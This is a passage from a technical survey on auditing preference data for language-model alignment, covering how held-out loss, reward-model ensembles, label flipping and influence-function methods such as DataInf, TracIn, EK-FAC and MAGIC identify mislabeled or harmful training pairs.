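Gao, Li and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the same dataset, with ten runs for each size. They fitted a curve to the win rate as training moved from easy pairs to hard ones. The curve peaked after the easiest 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model. They conclude that hard pairs exceed the capacity of the smaller models. Whether a label is correct does not depend on the model's size, so if larger models can learn from these pairs, many of their labels should be correct.

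The paper's printed examples support this for pairs of moderate difficulty. Near the 60% mark, where win rates began to fall, one prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response is correct, and the rejected one gives a number about a tenth of the right size. Another prompt asks for a translation from Japanese to Filipino. A small model might be unable to tell which answer is better in such pairs, even though the labels are right.

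ArmoRM's scores offer a further check, since ArmoRM was not used to compute the held-out losses. If most hard pairs were mislabeled, ArmoRM should usually score their rejected responses higher. Its margins were strongly negative more often on hard pairs than on easy ones, but the two distributions overlapped substantially.

Gao, Li and colleagues print the three pairs with the highest held-out loss and describe two of them as incorrectly labelled. In one pair, the prompt is to add punctuation to a phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response does only that, whereas the chosen one adds a long description of the route. In another, the prompt is a multiple-choice question, and the chosen response gushes about the World Cup without picking an option. The rejected responses in the three easiest pairs all have a similar gushing style. The model had probably learned to score that style low,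 which would explain the high loss on a pair where the gushing response is the chosen one.

The difference between model sizes could also arise because each model ranked the pairs by its own held-out losses. If the larger model is better at detecting wrong labels, it will place more of them at the end of its ranking, and its win rate will start to fall later. The peak could therefore move from 64% to 81% even if the same labels were wrong in both cases. Both effects may be at work, and having people reread the pairs between the two marks would help distinguish them.

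### What flipping the hardest 40% can show

Flipping a block of labels corrects the wrong ones but makes the right ones wrong. Leaving ties aside, if a share w of the labels is wrong before the flip, a share 1 − w is wrong afterwards, so flipping increases the number of errors whenever w is below one half.

Suppose that 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and that all of them are among the hardest 40% of pairs. Only a quarter of those hard pairs are then mislabeled, so flipping all of their labels would raise the share of wrong labels in the dataset from 10% to 30%. To break even, at least half of the hard pairs, or 20% of the dataset, would have to be mislabeled. This is unlikely in a dataset known for its quality.

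The failed flip is therefore good evidence that most of the hardest 40% of pairs are not mislabeled. It is weak evidence about the hardest 5%, because most of those labels could be wrong without changing the result. A better test would flip one tenth of the ranking at a time on a dataset with a known share of errors.

Gao, Li and colleagues also tried flipping only the UltraFeedback labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 15.4% for a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 19.1% for a Llama model. These small gains suggest that the wrong labels ArmoRM could detect were not the main problem.

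### A reward-model ensemble that found errors

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* came to a different conclusion about Anthropic-HH. It trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of each pair's ten margins. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean, which means that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even after training on those pairs.

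To check the labels, the team sorted a validation set by mean margin and had GPT-4 relabel it. GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the original labels in the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54.4% in pairs with margins near zero, and 95.6% in the 500 pairs with the highest margins. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but 16.4% agreement is hard to explain unless most of the lowest-margin labels are wrong or at least unusual.

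They then divided the training set into tenths by mean margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two were right about half the time, and the rest were useful. When they flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths and retrained, accuracy improved.

This is consistent with the flip on the Argilla data, because the ensemble study flipped a smaller block of a noisier dataset. Flipping 20% of a dataset breaks even when half of the flipped labels were wrong, so at least 10% of the dataset's labels must be wrong. If 13% of the labels in Anthropic-HH are wrong, as in Min and colleagues' sample, flipping the lowest fifth would help as long as that fifth contained about three quarters of the errors. Fewer would be enough if some of its pairs are ties, since flipping a tie does no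 damage. Extending the flip to the lowest 40% would have added pairs whose labels were no more accurate than chance.

By the same estimate, a negative mean margin is not enough to show that a label is wrong. If 13% of labels are wrong and 25% of pairs have negative mean margins, at most about half of the negative pairs can be mislabeled. The rest must be ties or correctly labeled.

The two studies also scored their pairs differently. Gao, Li and colleagues scored each pair with models that had not trained on it, so a pair could score as hard because the models lacked the knowledge to judge it. The ensemble had trained on the pairs it ranked for flipping, so it could learn unfamiliar but correct ones. A margin that stays negative after training may therefore be stronger evidence of a wrong label. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the GPT-4 check still found a strong relationship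 on validation pairs, which the ensemble had not trained on.

The two flip tests also measured different outcomes. The ensemble study reported the accuracy of a reward model, and Gao, Li and colleagues reported the quality of a language model's responses. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, repeated the ensemble method on Anthropic-HH with eight reward models and then trained a language model with DPO. They tried flipping between 10% and 40% of the pairs. In the best case, the model's responses had an average score of 5.25 from a separate reward model, compared with 6.00 without any cleaning. Removing the pairs instead of flipping them raised the score to 6.33.

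Better labels for a reward model may therefore not lead to better responses after DPO. One possible reason is that Yeh and Li first trained the language model to imitate the chosen responses, so flipping a label also changed which response it imitated. The better response in a pair can still be a poor example to imitate. The result of a flip test therefore depends on both whether the original label was wrong and whether the corrected pair is useful for training.

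### Near-ties, missing knowledge and minority preferences

Two responses of almost equal quality will usually have a margin near zero, so a small error in the model's scores can make it negative. In one example from *Secrets of RLHF*, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. The pair's mean margin across the ten reward models was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

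*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) isolates the effect of gap size by spacing a known set of scores evenly without changing their order. For example, scores of −1, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 would become −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Models trained on comparisons based on the evenly spaced scores ordered responses more accurately. The advantage was greatest for pairs whose original scores were closest, and it shrank as the training data grew. With more data, a correctly labelled near-tie should therefore be less likely to have a negative margin, and a clear mistake should stand out more.

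Near-ties are common in widely used preference datasets. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the two responses' ratings differed by less than one point in about half the pairs in both UltraFeedback and the Argilla data.

A pair can also be hard to learn because the model lacks the knowledge to tell which response is better, even if the two differ greatly in quality, as in the addition example. Leaving out such pairs can make the trained model worse. In Gao, Li and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, a Mistral model trained on all the pairs scored 30.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After training on only the easier half, it scored 14.5%. Adding the next-easiest 10% of the pairs brought the score back to 28.6%. Some of the loss came from correct answers in the wrong format, but the team also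 attributes it to the exclusion of mathematical pairs. A larger model can help to identify these pairs, because their margins should rise with the model's ability, while the margins of wrongly labelled pairs should become more negative.

A minority preference is harder to distinguish from an error. Suppose that a share q of annotators prefers response A to response B, and that the dataset contains many such judgments, each from one person. With m for the margin in favour of A, the average loss is:

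−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m)

This loss is smallest when σ(m) = q, or m = log[q / (1 − q)]. If 80% of people prefer A, the best margin is 1.39. A pair from the other 20% records B as chosen, so its margin is −1.39, and a model that has learned the population's preferences perfectly gives its label a probability of only 0.20. If everyone prefers A but 20% of the labels are mistakes, the formula and the margins are the same, so no score based only on these margins can distinguish an annotator who disagrees from one who was careless.

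*No Preference Left Behind* describes a similar case, in which the minority pairs had negative margins that kept falling during DPO. The pairs came from synthetic conversations about global issues, where the chosen responses expressed opinions in the proportions that surveys had found in three countries. According to the paper, opposing labels on the same prompt partly cancel, so the majority determines the direction of training. In such a case, an auditor who waits for later checkpoints will become more confident that the minority labels are wrong.

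Extra labels would help distinguish a slip from a minority preference. If five more people judge the pair, they will probably not repeat a slip, but about one of them will express a preference that 20% of people share. Annotator identities could also help, because a person with a minority view should express it consistently across related prompts.

Because a low margin has many causes, some developers use it to decide where to collect more labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) test their reward model on pairs that people have already checked. When it gets one wrong, they look up eight similar pairs in an unchecked pool and have language models relabel them, using human-labelled examples as a guide. They look up fewer when the model is right but unsure, and only one when it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. This procedure treats a negative margin on a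 checked pair as the reward model's mistake.

### Should developers train on easy or hard pairs?

Research on choosing training data offers contradictory advice. *Less is More* (2025) and *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recommend pairs with large margins, while *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends pairs with small margins. The disagreement matters for an audit because people often take an improvement after removing hard pairs as a sign that the labels were wrong.

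Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, tried to separate difficulty from other influences by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. Easier pairs, those with larger gaps between the two scores, led to better results for reward models, DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The advantage was largest for small models. The easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat the full dataset, and easier pairs still did better when the scores were noisy. If the oracle also determines which response is chosen, no label is wrong, yet the hard pairs are still worse for training, so an improvement after removing them is not evidence of labelling errors.

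Pang and colleagues also found this pattern when they instead measured difficulty by the gap between the two responses' original ratings. They drew 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels in UltraFeedback and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each sample. Under DPO, results got worse as the gaps got smaller. They suggest the cause is likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses instead of raising that of the chosen one. This can happen when the two responses are very similar, even if the label is right.

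They then used DPO for the easier pairs and, for those with a gap below 0.5, trained the model to imitate the chosen response. The resulting model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. The benefit depended on the cutoff, and the win rate fell to 6.5% with a cutoff of 1.0 and 3.8% with a cutoff of 1.5. Imitation ignores the rejected response, so it works as long as the chosen one is good, even if it isn't the better of the two. The result therefore shows that close pairs can contain useful text, but not that their labels are correct.

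Qi and colleagues present the main evidence that hard pairs are useful for training. They used an already tuned Llama model to calculate implicit margins on four datasets and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. They then trained a separate model on these pairs with DPO. It beat a model trained on all the data on seven of eight win rates, and it beat a model trained on a random 10% on all eight. Reward models benefited less. Those trained on the hard pairs always beat those trained on a random 10%, but they beat those trained on the full dataset in only one of four cases.

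Their theoretical argument does not quite match their method. They note that small positive margins produce larger gradients than large positive ones, and they set negative margins aside as undesirable. But they rank pairs by signed margin, so the most negative ones, where the model contradicts the label most strongly, come first. On a dataset with many errors, this rule would select a large share of the mislabeled pairs. Three of their four datasets have machine-made labels, which may be consistent enough to limit this problem. On the fourth, SHP, which has human labels, win rates were only slightly above those for the full dataset.

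Qi and colleagues also report that their selection beat Selective DPO, but they limited both methods to 10% of the data. Gao, Li and colleagues had already found that keeping too few easy pairs hurts performance, and used 50% of UltraFeedback. The 10% limit made the comparison unfair and explains why the easiest tenth did badly, but it doesn't explain why the hardest tenth did so well. Part of the reason could be that Qi and colleagues measured difficulty with a different model from the one they trained, so the pairs they classed as hard may not have been hard for the trained model.

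In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) resolve part of the dispute by separating two quantities. The explicit margin, from a reward model, indicates how much the two responses differ in quality, while the implicit margin indicates how strongly the language model already prefers one of them. A pair with a large explicit margin and a small implicit one is easy by the first measure, hard by the second, and probably worth learning from.

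| Source | Measure of difficulty | Pairs that worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, Li and colleagues | Held-out loss under DPO | Easier, with more hard pairs for larger models |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Gap between an oracle's scores | Easier |
| Pang and colleagues | Gap between the original ratings | Easier under DPO |
| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit margin of a separate model | Harder |
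| Huang and colleagues | Explicit and implicit margins together | Large explicit margin, small implicit margin |

Another apparent disagreement comes from a different use of the word "hard". *Hard Examples Are All You Need* recommends the hardest examples for GRPO, but in that paper a hard example is a task the starting model usually fails, not a close choice between two recorded responses.

Huang and colleagues scored each pair by subtracting the absolute implicit margin from the absolute explicit margin, then trained models on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 points for a Gemma model.

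Huang and colleagues ignore the signs of the margins to avoid wrong labels. In one example, a reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 above the correct one, while the language model favored the correct answer, with an implicit margin of −5.5. Ordinary subtraction would give the pair a score of 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and make it a top choice for training. Ignoring the signs lowers the score to 0.7, below that method's average of about 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels more often among pairs selected this way. The excluded pairs are the ones for an auditor to reread first, because the two models have large margins in opposite directions.

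## How do influence estimates connect a single label to a model's behaviour?

Confidence, forgetting counts and held-out loss describe how well a model predicts a pair's own label. An influence score estimates how training on that pair changes the model's loss on other pairs. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know but harder to calculate, and for large models most methods rely on rough approximations. In retraining experiments, the approximate scores have separated the most and least influential parts of a dataset but have been much worse at picking out individual examples.

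### Retraining without one example

The most direct way to measure a pair's effect is to train the model with and without it and compare the losses on a validation set. Doing this for every training pair in Anthropic-HH would take 160,801 runs. Two runs on identical data also differ because training starts from random values and takes the data in random order. This noise could easily exceed the effect of a single pair.

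Influence functions, a technique from statistics, replace the retraining with calculus. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Instead of removing an example z, they increase its weight in the training loss by a small amount ε. If θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on one example, the new parameters minimise:

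(1/n) [ℓ(z₁, θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ, θ)] + ε ℓ(z, θ)

Before the change, the model is at the minimum of the ordinary training loss, where the gradient is zero. The extra term adds a gradient of εg, where g is the gradient of the loss on z. The parameters have to move by some amount Δθ to bring the total back to zero. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, gives the change in the gradient as the parameters move. To a first approximation:

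HΔθ + εg = 0, so Δθ = −εH⁻¹g

If v is the gradient of the validation loss, that loss changes by v · Δθ. Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

influence(z) = −v · H⁻¹g

A positive score means more weight on z raises the validation loss, so z is harmful. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in validation loss is the score divided by −n.

Papers differ on the sign of influence scores. Min and colleagues also treat positive scores as harmful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, drop the minus sign from the formula, so high scores indicate helpful pairs. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, keep the minus sign but negate the result to get what they call contribution scores. An auditor who deletes the highest-scoring pairs without checking the sign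 could remove the most useful ones.

### The score for a preference pair

The gradient of the preference loss is −(1 − σ(m))∇m, where ∇m is the gradient of the margin. The factor 1 − σ(m) is the residual, the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. With u for the residual, the influence of a training pair on one validation pair is:

influence = −u(validation) × u(training) × [∇m(validation) · H⁻¹∇m(training)]

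The auditor adds up these values over a set of validation pairs. In a reward model, ∇m is the gradient of the chosen response's score minus the gradient of the rejected response's score. Under DPO, it is β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Much of what the two responses share, such as their topic, therefore cancels out.

Suppose a reward model scores responses on two features, accuracy and agreement with the user. Training adjusts one weight for each feature, and the score also includes a fixed part from an earlier model. The margin's gradient is then the difference between the two responses' features. In the validation pair this difference is (1, −1), so the chosen response is more accurate and agrees less with the user. Its residual is 0.6. If the auditor replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves gradients unchanged, two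 training pairs get these scores:

| Training pair | Feature difference | Residual | Product with (1, −1) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.5 | −0.8 | +0.24 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.30 |

Pair A's score is −0.6 × 0.5 × (−0.8) = +0.24. Training on it raises the weight on agreement five times as much as the weight on accuracy, which pushes the model towards the rejected response in the validation pair. Training on pair B raises only the weight on accuracy, which helps the model favour the chosen response.

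The chosen response in pair A is also slightly more accurate than the rejected one. A careful reviewer might well keep the label, even though training on pair A makes the model worse on the validation pair. A positive influence score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the label is wrong.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian accounts for the other training examples. If many of them depend on a certain combination of parameters, one example can't change that combination much. Koh and Liang show why this matters with a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appears to help with a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and so neither are their products. With the Hessian, many of the 7s turn out to be harmful.

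Min and colleagues train their reward model with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, but the model still has about 42 million trainable parameters. Its Hessian would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by solving for H⁻¹v iteratively, which works for small networks. Researchers usually simplify further for language models.

Replacing H with the identity matrix, as in the example, reduces the score to a product of two gradients. This avoids computing second derivatives, but it assumes that the loss has the same curvature in every direction in parameter space.

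**Checkpoints.** TracIn, a method from 2020, follows the training run instead of asking how its minimum would move. One step of gradient descent on a pair, with learning rate η, changes the parameters by −ηg and the validation loss by about −η(v · g). TracIn adds these changes over a set of saved checkpoints:

influence = −[η₁(v₁ · g₁) + η₂(v₂ · g₂) + …]

This doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum, but it ignores how an early step changes all the later ones.

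**DataInf.** This method, which both Min and colleagues and Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju use, estimates the Hessian from the training gradients. For each gradient gⱼ it forms the matrix gⱼgⱼᵀ and adds damping, a constant λ on the diagonal that makes the matrix invertible. The accurate course would be to average these matrices and then invert the result. DataInf inverts each one first and averages the inverses, because each has a simple formula:

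H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) × the sum over j of [I − gⱼgⱼᵀ / (λ + gⱼ · gⱼ)]

Here I is the identity matrix. After multiplying by v and g, only products of gradients remain, and these are quick to compute. However, changing the order of inverting and averaging changes the result. With one parameter, a damping of 0.1 and squared gradients of 1 and 0, inverting the average gives 1.67, while averaging the inverses gives 5.45. The worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. Min and colleagues point out that nobody can measure the actual error in a large language model because the exact calculation is infeasible.

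K-FAC approximates each layer's part of the Hessian as a product of two much smaller matrices, and EK-FAC adds a correction to this approximation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters, while the previous largest had 300 million.

**Compressed gradients.** Min and colleagues also shorten each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000, so that they can store one for every pair. They shuffle the entries, multiply each by a random number and add up the entries within equal-sized bins. Suppose the random numbers s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1, and two entries from each of two gradients fall into the same bin. The product of the bins is:

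(s₁a₁ + s₂a₂)(s₁b₁ + s₂b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + s₁s₂(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)

The first two terms are the product the auditor wants. The last term is an error that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so these errors mostly cancel over many bins. Compression therefore adds noise to the scores but no systematic error, and it speeds up the calculation.

### Bad pairs that the model has already fitted

A training pair's influence score is proportional to its residual, so the score falls as the model fits the pair. Suppose training continues until the model gives pair A's label a probability of 0.97, which lowers the pair's residual from 0.5 to 0.03. If the validation residual stays at 0.6, pair A's score falls from 0.24 to 0.014. An auditor who sorts by influence would then probably miss the pair, even though its label is the same and training on it has already changed the model.

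Much of this fall comes from using the identity matrix. Taking pairs A and B as the whole training set, the Hessian is easy to calculate:

| Matrix in place of H | Pair A's score, residual 0.5 | Pair A's score, residual 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.24 | 0.014 |
| Hessian of pairs A and B | 2.40 | 1.24 |
| The same Hessian with damping of 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.14 |

As the model fits pair A, the loss becomes flatter in the direction that only pair A determines. The inverse Hessian grows in that direction, which offsets most of the drop in the gradient. Damping limits this growth, so the score falls sharply again. The table only illustrates the arithmetic, since two pairs like these have no finite minimum. But a memorised label's score can fall in the same way in a large model, because few other examples affect the parameters that store the label, and practical methods either damp the Hessian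 or leave it out.

Adding up a pair's scores across checkpoints helps because the total includes its influence before its residual shrank. If pair A's residual is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.03 at three checkpoints, each with a learning rate of 1, its total score is 0.35, compared with 0.014 at the last checkpoint alone. An auditor could also use only early checkpoints, much as Pleiss and colleagues stopped measuring margins before their networks began to memorise.

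Another remedy is to scale every gradient to the same length, which removes the residual from the formula. Pair A then scores 0.55 however well the model has fitted it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, do this to keep unusually large gradients from dominating, but the scaling also inflates the scores of some trivial examples. When they searched for the sources of facts that a model had learned, 22% of the top results were fragments without a verb, such as the place and date that open a news report. They attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text.

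### The choice of validation set

An influence score depends on the validation set as much as on the training pair. If the validation pair in the example differed by (1, 1) instead of (1, −1), its chosen response would be both more accurate and more agreeable. Pair A's score would change from +0.24 to −0.36, while pair B's would stay at −0.30, so pair A would look more useful than pair B instead of harmful.

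Min and colleagues recommend choosing a validation set to suit the fault an auditor wants to find. For example, to find labels that favour long responses, they use validation pairs whose chosen responses are short and helpful. An auditor therefore has to suspect a particular fault before looking for it, or have a trusted set broad enough to expose many kinds of fault.

One of their simulations tested labellers with different priorities. They created two artificial labellers who gave different weights to HelpSteer2's human ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. "Alice", the expert, labelled 432 validation pairs, and "Bob" labelled 8,218 training pairs. Bob applied his own weights without error, so his labels were harmful only by Alice's standard. The researchers divided Bob's pairs into helpful and harmful ones by their influence on Alice's pairs, then used this division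 to fit new weights for Bob. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%. Two methods based on distance from the validation examples made his labels worse.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju used validation data to explain changes they had already observed. In work first released in 2024, they tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic-HH. On average, the models became better at recognising immoral acts, but they agreed more often with stereotypes, gave fewer truthful answers and leaked more private information. For each behaviour, the team built validation pairs from the models' responses before and after a training step. They used DataInf to estimate how much each training pair had contributed to the change.

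For DPO, the influence formula can be applied directly to the language model. With a separate reward model, the formula can trace a label's influence only as far as the reward model's scores, because the reinforcement learning that follows does not train on the preference pairs. The resulting influence score therefore leaves out how the reward model's scores change the language model's behaviour.

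The researchers have only weak evidence that the scores are right. The average contributions mostly matched the observed changes, and the scores of hand-picked examples mostly matched the researchers' intuition. They did not retrain the models without the highest-scoring pairs. They also trained all of each model's parameters and then converted the result to LoRA form to suit DataInf, and this conversion adds another approximation.

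Influence can also be estimated on targets other than validation loss. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fitted a simple linear model that predicts when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refuses a request, using 75 features of its internal activity. They then estimated how each of 200 training examples would change that linear model. These estimates can show which kind of request an example affects, and retraining without examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. But on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the linear model was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. An example's influence on such a weak predictor may be a poor guide to its influence on the language model.

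### Truncated influence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the pairs with the most helpful scores are the best ones to train on. They drew a probing set from UltraFeedback, with 5,000 pairs for training, 3,000 for validation and 300 for testing. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, with DPO for five epochs. After each epoch, they used the identity matrix to calculate every training pair's influence, sorted the pairs into three equal groups, and continued training from that checkpoint on each group separately.

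| Estimated effect of the group | Their name for it | Loss on test pairs | Margin on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful | Small influence | Rose | Fell below zero |
| In between | Medium influence | Fell steadily | Rose |
| Most helpful | Large influence | Fell, then rose | Kept rising |

The loss and the average margin can rise together. Suppose two test pairs both have a margin of 1, so their average loss is 0.31. If one margin rises to 5 and the other falls to −1, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 0.66 because the first pair's loss falls by only 0.31 while the second's rises by 1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to a narrow set of pairs. They propose a truncated influence function, which keeps only pairs whose scores lie between two thresholds.

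They argue that validation labels are themselves subjective, so a pair can match the validation gradient too closely. That is plausible, but gradient size may also matter. Pairs with extreme scores tend to have large gradients, and further training on them alone could push the model too far even if every label were right. The middle group may also contain memorised bad pairs, whose scores have shrunk towards zero.

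The most harmful group matters most for an audit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe its pairs as probably noisy or ambiguous, but they infer this from the training curves. Pan and colleagues estimate, using an automated method, that about 6% of the labels in UltraFeedback are wrong. Even if all of those were in this group, which makes up a third of the data, more than four fifths of its pairs would be correctly labelled.

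The scores also correlate with the implicit reward margin, which takes less compute to calculate. In the Llama model the correlation was 0.67, so pairs with low margins tended to have harmful scores. A second substitute, a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a model trained on the validation set, had a higher correlation with influence, 0.77 in the Qwen model. A low margin and a harmful influence score for the same pair are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence.

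Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that a pair's value depends on the model. They combined the two substitutes to select training data for five models of 410 million to 8 billion parameters. The selections differed, but models from the same family shared more of their selected pairs than models from different families. Because the scores vary between models, they must partly measure something other than whether the label is right, such as what each model still has to learn.

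### Do the estimates predict retraining?

Koh and Liang tested their predictions by retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for the 500 most influential examples. Their derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex in the model's parameters, which gives it a single minimum, and that training has reached that minimum. Large language models satisfy neither condition. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju justify using DataInf on the grounds that the preference loss is convex. It is convex in the margin, but not necessarily in a neural network's parameters, because the margin is not a linear function of them.

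*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, therefore interprets influence more cautiously. It treats a score as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of how the model would change if retrained without that sentence.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence scores performed poorly in most of their tests. In one, they fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. They gave each model harmful prompts and checked whether the training example with the highest influence score for its response was harmful. For comparison, they looked for the training example whose internal representation in the model was most similar.

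| Harmful share of the data | DataInf, Llama 2 | DataInf, Mistral | Similarity, Llama 2 | Similarity, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 7.5% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| 8% | 7.3% | 10.0% | 97.7% | 96.0% |

In the last row, picking an example at random would succeed 8% of the time, so DataInf did no better than chance. This matters for audits because bad examples are usually a small minority. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) offers a possible reason why representations work better. It argues that one example's effect is spread so thinly over billions of parameters that noise hides it, so it calculates gradients with respect to the model's internal representations instead.

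Li, Zhao and colleagues give three explanations for the failures. One is approximation error. They show that when a model has many parameters and the Hessian has low rank, even a little damping makes the Hessian's inverse close to a multiple of the identity. This would explain why methods with and without a Hessian gave similar results in their tests. Another is that fine-tuning may not converge, which makes the gradients unstable.

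Their third explanation is that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the Llama model's parameters equally far, but the model complied with 0.48% of harmful prompts after the harmless data and 90.95% after the harmful data. This is a weak objection because it considers only how far the parameters moved. An influence score also accounts for direction, since it multiplies the change in parameters by the validation gradient.

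Their test also assumes that the most influential example must be harmful. A harmless example could have a real effect on the response, for instance by teaching the model to write numbered steps. However, they also retrained models on the examples each method selected, and the influence methods again did worse than similarity on two of three tasks.

**Exact influence.** *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) offers evidence that poor influence estimates are due to the approximations used, not the idea of influence itself. The method works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how the final loss depends on each example's weight. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google language model, then retrained it many times, leaving out a different random 1% of the data each time. MAGIC's predicted losses correlated with the actual losses at 0.97, while EK-FAC and another approximate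 method did no better than random guessing.

This result holds under favourable conditions. Some training procedures need adjusting before small changes in the data have predictable effects. Ilyas and Engstrom also fixed the starting point of training and the order of the data, so they predicted how one particular run would have changed. *f-INE* (2025) instead allows for randomness, treating influence as a statistical test of whether an example's effect stands out from the variation between runs.

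MAGIC's predictions also got worse when the team removed up to 20% of the data. The method adds up individual effects, which fails when examples duplicate one another. If 500 pairs all train a model to flatter, removing all of them could change its behaviour a great deal even though removing one may change almost nothing.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each quantity it explains. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that one pass can handle a combination of validation examples. An audit that uses the total loss on a single validation set would therefore need only one pass. To study many examples separately, they estimate all the scores from a few well-chosen combinations.

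**Controlled removal.** Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether influential examples contain what the model learned from them. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then repeated the training without any sentence containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the original models learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences were presumably responsible, and a good influence method should find them.

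On average it did, but unevenly. Among the ten highest-scoring sentences, the share that contained the pattern reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35%. K-FAC gave the most consistent results and the identity matrix the weakest. Many of the top sentences without the pattern were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". An auditor who uses influence scores may therefore find pairs that contribute to a fault without showing it openly.

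For two of the four grammatical patterns, the method worked well only when Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each sentence's influence on an incorrect version of the test example. Preference losses already contain a similar contrast between two responses, so influence scores may be more useful for preference pairs than for ordinary text.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) retrained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on subsets of a dataset of 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Training on the full dataset made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The team repeated each test with 12 combinations of starting points and data orders,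 so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient products scaled to equal length. Ilyas and Engstrom found EK-FAC useless, but their test was harder. A random 1% of the data contains both helpful and harmful examples, whose effects mostly cancel. The top fifth contains more than a thousand examples with scores at the same end of the scale, so errors in individual scores matter less. Paulo and colleagues also calculated the scores by comparing good and bad answers to the same question, which removes features that all answers share.

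The scores worked best on the model that produced them. Scores from other models still helped, but less, which supports Zhang, Wang and colleagues' claim that an example's value depends on the model. However, Paulo and colleagues, like Ilyas and Engstrom, trained models to imitate responses, not to choose between two of them. The closest test on preference pairs is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who continued training on thirds of the data.

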